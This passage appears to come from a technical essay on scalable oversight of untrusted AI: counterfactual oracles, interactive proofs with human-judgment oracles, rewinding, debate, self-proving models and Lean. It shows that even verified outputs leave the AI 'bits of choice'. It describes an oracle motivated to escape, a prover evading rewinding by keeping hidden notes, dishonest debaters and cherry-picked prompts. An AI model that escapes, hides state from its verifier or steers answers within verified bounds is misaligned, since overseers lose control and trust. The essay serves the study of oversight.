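Contrary to Christiano, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that escape brings the oracle the highest possible reward, so it would give up any ordinary reward to escape. Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, deals with this by rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer, so that it has nothing to gain from influencing a reader. On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system scores it and gives the reward. On all other occasions, people shut the oracle down without any reward before they read its answer.

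If the automatic system rewarded every valid proof equally, such an oracle would have no reason to prefer or avoid a harmful proof. To get the canonical proof, people would have to reward shorter proofs more and, among proofs of the same length, reward those earlier in dictionary order more. They would still be relying on the oracle's incentive, with no evidence that it had sent the first proof in this order that it could find.

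## Do current ways of checking AI output fix the answer or only its correctness?

Most current methods check only correctness. Suppose an AI system writes a contract and then proves that a lawyer would approve it. The claim "a lawyer would approve this contract" is either true or false, so the system cannot choose the verdict. But a lawyer might approve any of a million different contracts, and the system decides which one to submit. This gives it about 20 bits of choice, which even a perfect check of the claim would not reduce.

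### Proofs that rely on human judgment

In ordinary interactive proofs, the verifier V knows every step of the computation. When people oversee an AI system, some steps may be human judgments or lookups in a large database. Theorists treat these steps as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, ICML 2026) shows how one untrusted AI system can convince V of the output of such a computation, while V consults the oracle far less often than the computation does.

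This cannot work for every computation, because if the output depends on every oracle answer, V has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore study two settings.

In the first, the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their fastest protocol for this setting has three steps:

1. The prover runs the computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer. It sends V a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing the record later.
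2. The prover proves that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output.
3. V picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and V puts the same questions to the oracle.

If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, because the computation is robust to errors in any smaller share. V's sample misses all the wrong answers with probability at most about 14%, and V can reduce this by repeating the protocol. With ε = 1%, V asks the oracle 200 questions per run, whether the computation makes ten thousand queries or ten million. The protocol assumes that the prover cannot break the cryptography. Other versions withstand a prover with unlimited computing power but require more work from V.

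In the second setting, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. A standard encoding turns any database into such a polynomial. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes the questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. V picks a random point u and uses one oracle query to check that F(u) is the oracle's answer to G(u). As in the sum-check protocol, checking a random point almost certainly detects even one wrong answer in the record.

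The paper contains no experiment, and Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. In both settings, V checks whether a known computation outputs 1 on a given input, a question with one right answer. But if the input is a contract that the AI system wrote, the system chose what to write before the proof began.

### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the cryptography with rewinding, which requires V to control the prover's machine. V saves the AI system's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The system does not remember the first question, so its second reply cannot depend on it. Its replies therefore work like a text written in advance, of which V reads only a few positions. This holds even for a prover with unlimited computing power, but it fails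 if the system can keep notes somewhere that V does not restore.

An experiment tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle is a small classifier that receives only six nonzero pixels of an image and names the right digit 59.4% of the time. The computation runs the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and outputs 1 if it favors a given digit on more than half of them. For the median image, about 31% of the oracle's answers could change without affecting the output, so about 76 checks were enough to reduce the chance of accepting a false output to below one in a trillion.

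| Views in the computation | Oracle queries by V | Time to run the computation directly | V's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.00006 ms | 0.45 ms |
| 65,536 | 76 | 0.015 ms | 0.7 ms |
| about 1 million | 76 | 0.24 ms | 0.9 ms |
| about 67 million | 80 | 16 ms | 1.9 ms |

V is faster than direct computation only above about seven million views, and at the largest sizes the prover takes about 60 times as long as direct computation. These times favor direct computation because each oracle answer was a quick table lookup. If each answer took a person a minute, asking 80 questions instead of 67 million would matter far more than the milliseconds of running time measured here.

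The test was also easy, because Guan and colleagues used only images for which the computation was fairly robust. They point out that, for a simple majority, V could do without the prover by sampling about as many views itself.

As before, V verifies the output of a known computation. Here the output can be many bits long, but only one value is right.

### Debate

In debate, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judges who wins. A judge who cannot follow a long argument may still be able to settle the one small step on which the systems end up disagreeing. Chen and colleagues object that this requires two systems of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful.

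The 2018 analysis allowed both systems unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras limited them to polynomial time. They showed that, under suitable assumptions, a constant number of human judgments can settle the output of any polynomial-time computation. However, in some debates a dishonest system can quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponential time to refute.

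The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for claims that don't depend too heavily on any single piece of evidence. One system, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims. The other, Bob, either disputes one of these or objects that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice claims that 66 papers meet this standard. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 don't meet it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding one if he picks a paper at random. If Alice claims only 50 papers, a single bad one could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let Bob object to a claim with so little margin, and Alice loses if he does.

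Bob can dispute a smaller claim in the same way, by making Alice split it further. If each claim is split into 99 at each of five levels, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. If Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each level, he needs at most about 1,000 tries on average to reach a false one at the bottom. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both systems on every individual question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) covers the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

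These results are theorems, but the experimental evidence for debate is mixed. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which judges did better with a debate than with a single AI adviser, but gained relatively little over judging alone.

The judge decides a yes-or-no question, so again only one verdict is right, but this can leave much of the answer open. In Li and colleagues' main example, an AI agent carries out a social science project in which many decisions have several plausible options. If there are 20 decisions with three justified options each, Alice can choose from about 3.5 billion justified analyses, or about 32 bits of choice. Bob cannot win by attacking any of these analyses, because they are all justified. Li and colleagues mention the bad practice of calculating hundreds of statistics and reporting the most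 surprising one. To catch this, the debate has to cover how Alice selected her analysis as well as whether it is correct.

### Trained verifiers and self-proving models

Hammond and Adam-Day train a neural network as the verifier, so that it learns which questions to ask. They prove that a prover and a verifier form a valid interactive proof exactly when their strategies are in approximate equilibrium in a certain game where the verifier commits to its strategy first. But training may not reach this equilibrium, so the theorem does not guarantee that a given trained verifier is reliable.

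In Hammond and Adam-Day's main experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program did what its description required. They took two human-written solutions to each coding problem and inserted a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. The provers were copies of GPT-4o, and the verifiers were copies of the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Verifiers that could question one or two provers were around 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their current methods do not guarantee safety.

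Whether a given program meets its description has one right answer, but many programs can meet the same description. In another experiment, on whether two small graphs are isomorphic, the verifier can pick a random vertex in one graph and ask the prover for a similar vertex in the other. The prover may answer with any similar vertex, whereas a canonical proof leads to one particular isomorphism.

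Shafi Goldwasser, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on pseudodeterministic proofs, also co-wrote *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, people write the verifier by hand and train only the model, which must give an answer and prove it to the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the guarantee is stronger against wrong answers than for right ones. Whatever the input, no model can convince the verifier of a wrong answer except with small probability, but the trained model is guaranteed to convince it of right answers only at some average rate over many inputs.

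Amit and colleagues give two ways to train the model. It can learn from records of successful proofs, or it can interact with the verifier and receive a reward when the verifier accepts. They tested the approach by training a model to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. According to the summary site Papernotes, the best version proved its answer correct 96% of the time.

Two numbers have only one greatest common divisor, so the model can give only one correct answer, though it may be able to give different proofs. A standard way to prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is to check that 6 divides both and to write 6 as an integer combination of them. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 must then divide 6. Infinitely many combinations work, including 2 · 12 − 18 and 18 − 12, and a verifier that checks only the arithmetic accepts all of them.

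### Machine-checked mathematics

The proof checker Lean either accepts or rejects a formal proof. Its logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so its verdict cannot single out one of them.

For example, Lean accepted the proof of the recent 3-SUM result, so the proof is very likely right. But this doesn't show how many other proofs Claude could have produced or why it produced this one.

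The text of a formal proof can involve far more choice than the verdict. A simple program could standardize the names by replacing them with numbers, but the method and the intermediate results would still be the author's choice.

The author may also choose which statement to prove. Alman and Vassilevska Williams solve 3-SUM in n^1.9992 steps, and the same proof would justify a claim of n^1.9993 or n^1.9995. To limit an untrusted system to one bit, a user has to write the formal statement and look only at Lean's verdict. The verdict is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true. But a mathematician who wants to understand the proof has to read it, and a programmer who wants to use the algorithm needs to see it.

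### Why the same prompt can give different outputs

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but on commercial services it often doesn't.

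The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. In an example from a post on OpenAI's forum about *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost, but subtracting 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

In a September 2025 passage that the blogger Willison (2025) quotes, Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the order in which a server adds numbers varies mainly because the server's load varies. Many people had thought the cause was parallel processors finishing at unpredictable times. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the sums can change which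 one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Rounding an estimate that lies close to a boundary causes the same problem for pseudodeterministic algorithms.

The remedy is batch-invariant computation, which adds the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Morph (2026), reports that 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different outputs without this change and identical outputs with it. Morph puts the overhead of full repeatability at about 34%. Repeatability can also help with training. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte describe experiments in which reinforcement learning became unstable unless it had repeatable outputs or a statistical correction.

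When outputs are repeatable, an auditor with the same model, software and prompt can rerun a request and compare the texts character by character. A mismatch suggests that the provider used a different model, changed the prompt or had a hardware fault. Gat and Goldwasser suggested using canonical answers to check delegated computations in the same way.

A match shows which computation the provider ran, but not why the model gives this correct answer rather than another, since a model can give the same answer every time and that answer can still be particular to that model. A supplier that writes the prompt can also try 1,000 wordings and keep the one whose output it likes best. This gives it up to about 10 bits of choice, and every rerun will still confirm the result.

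### Adapting these methods to canonical answers

None of these methods requires a canonical answer, but some could be adapted to require one. Self-proving models may be the easiest to adapt, because people write the verifier. That verifier could come from a canonical proof, such as the one for 3-SUM, and its guarantee would hold for any model, regardless of its training. The model would have to learn to prove that no earlier answer exists. The experiment with greatest common divisors does not test this, because each input has only one correct answer.

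With Guan and colleagues' protocol, V could specify a computation that goes through a fixed list of contracts and returns the first one the oracle approves. Only one output would then be right. But this computation is far from robust, because a single mistaken approval early in the list changes the output. Suppose the list has 1,000 contracts, and the computation asks 100 people about each and takes the majority view. Even if all 100 people always agree, changing about 50 of the 100,000 answers is enough to change the result. So ε is at most about 0.05%, and at 2/ε questions per run, V would have to ask about 4,000 questions, or four per contract, and might as well go through the list itself.

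A vote can be much more robust. If 1,000 people each choose their favorite contract, and the winner gets 400 votes and the runner-up 200, at least 100 votes must change to produce a different winner or a tie. With ε just under 10%, V needs to check only about 20 votes per run. However, if the winner leads by a single vote, V has to check almost all the votes. The AI system also must not write the list of contracts, because it could bias the vote by leaving some out.

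Debate has the same difficulty verifying that a contract is the first acceptable one. If Alice submits the last contract on the list, she has to claim that none of the 999 before it is acceptable, and one exception would make her wrong. If there is only one exception, Bob has a 1 in 999 chance of finding it by picking a contract at random. Under Li and colleagues' rules, he could also object that the claim is too sensitive, and Alice might lose even though she is right. If Bob can find the exception, the judge can check it by reading one contract once Bob names it. As with two opposed provers for satisfiability, this works only if Bob is honest and able enough.
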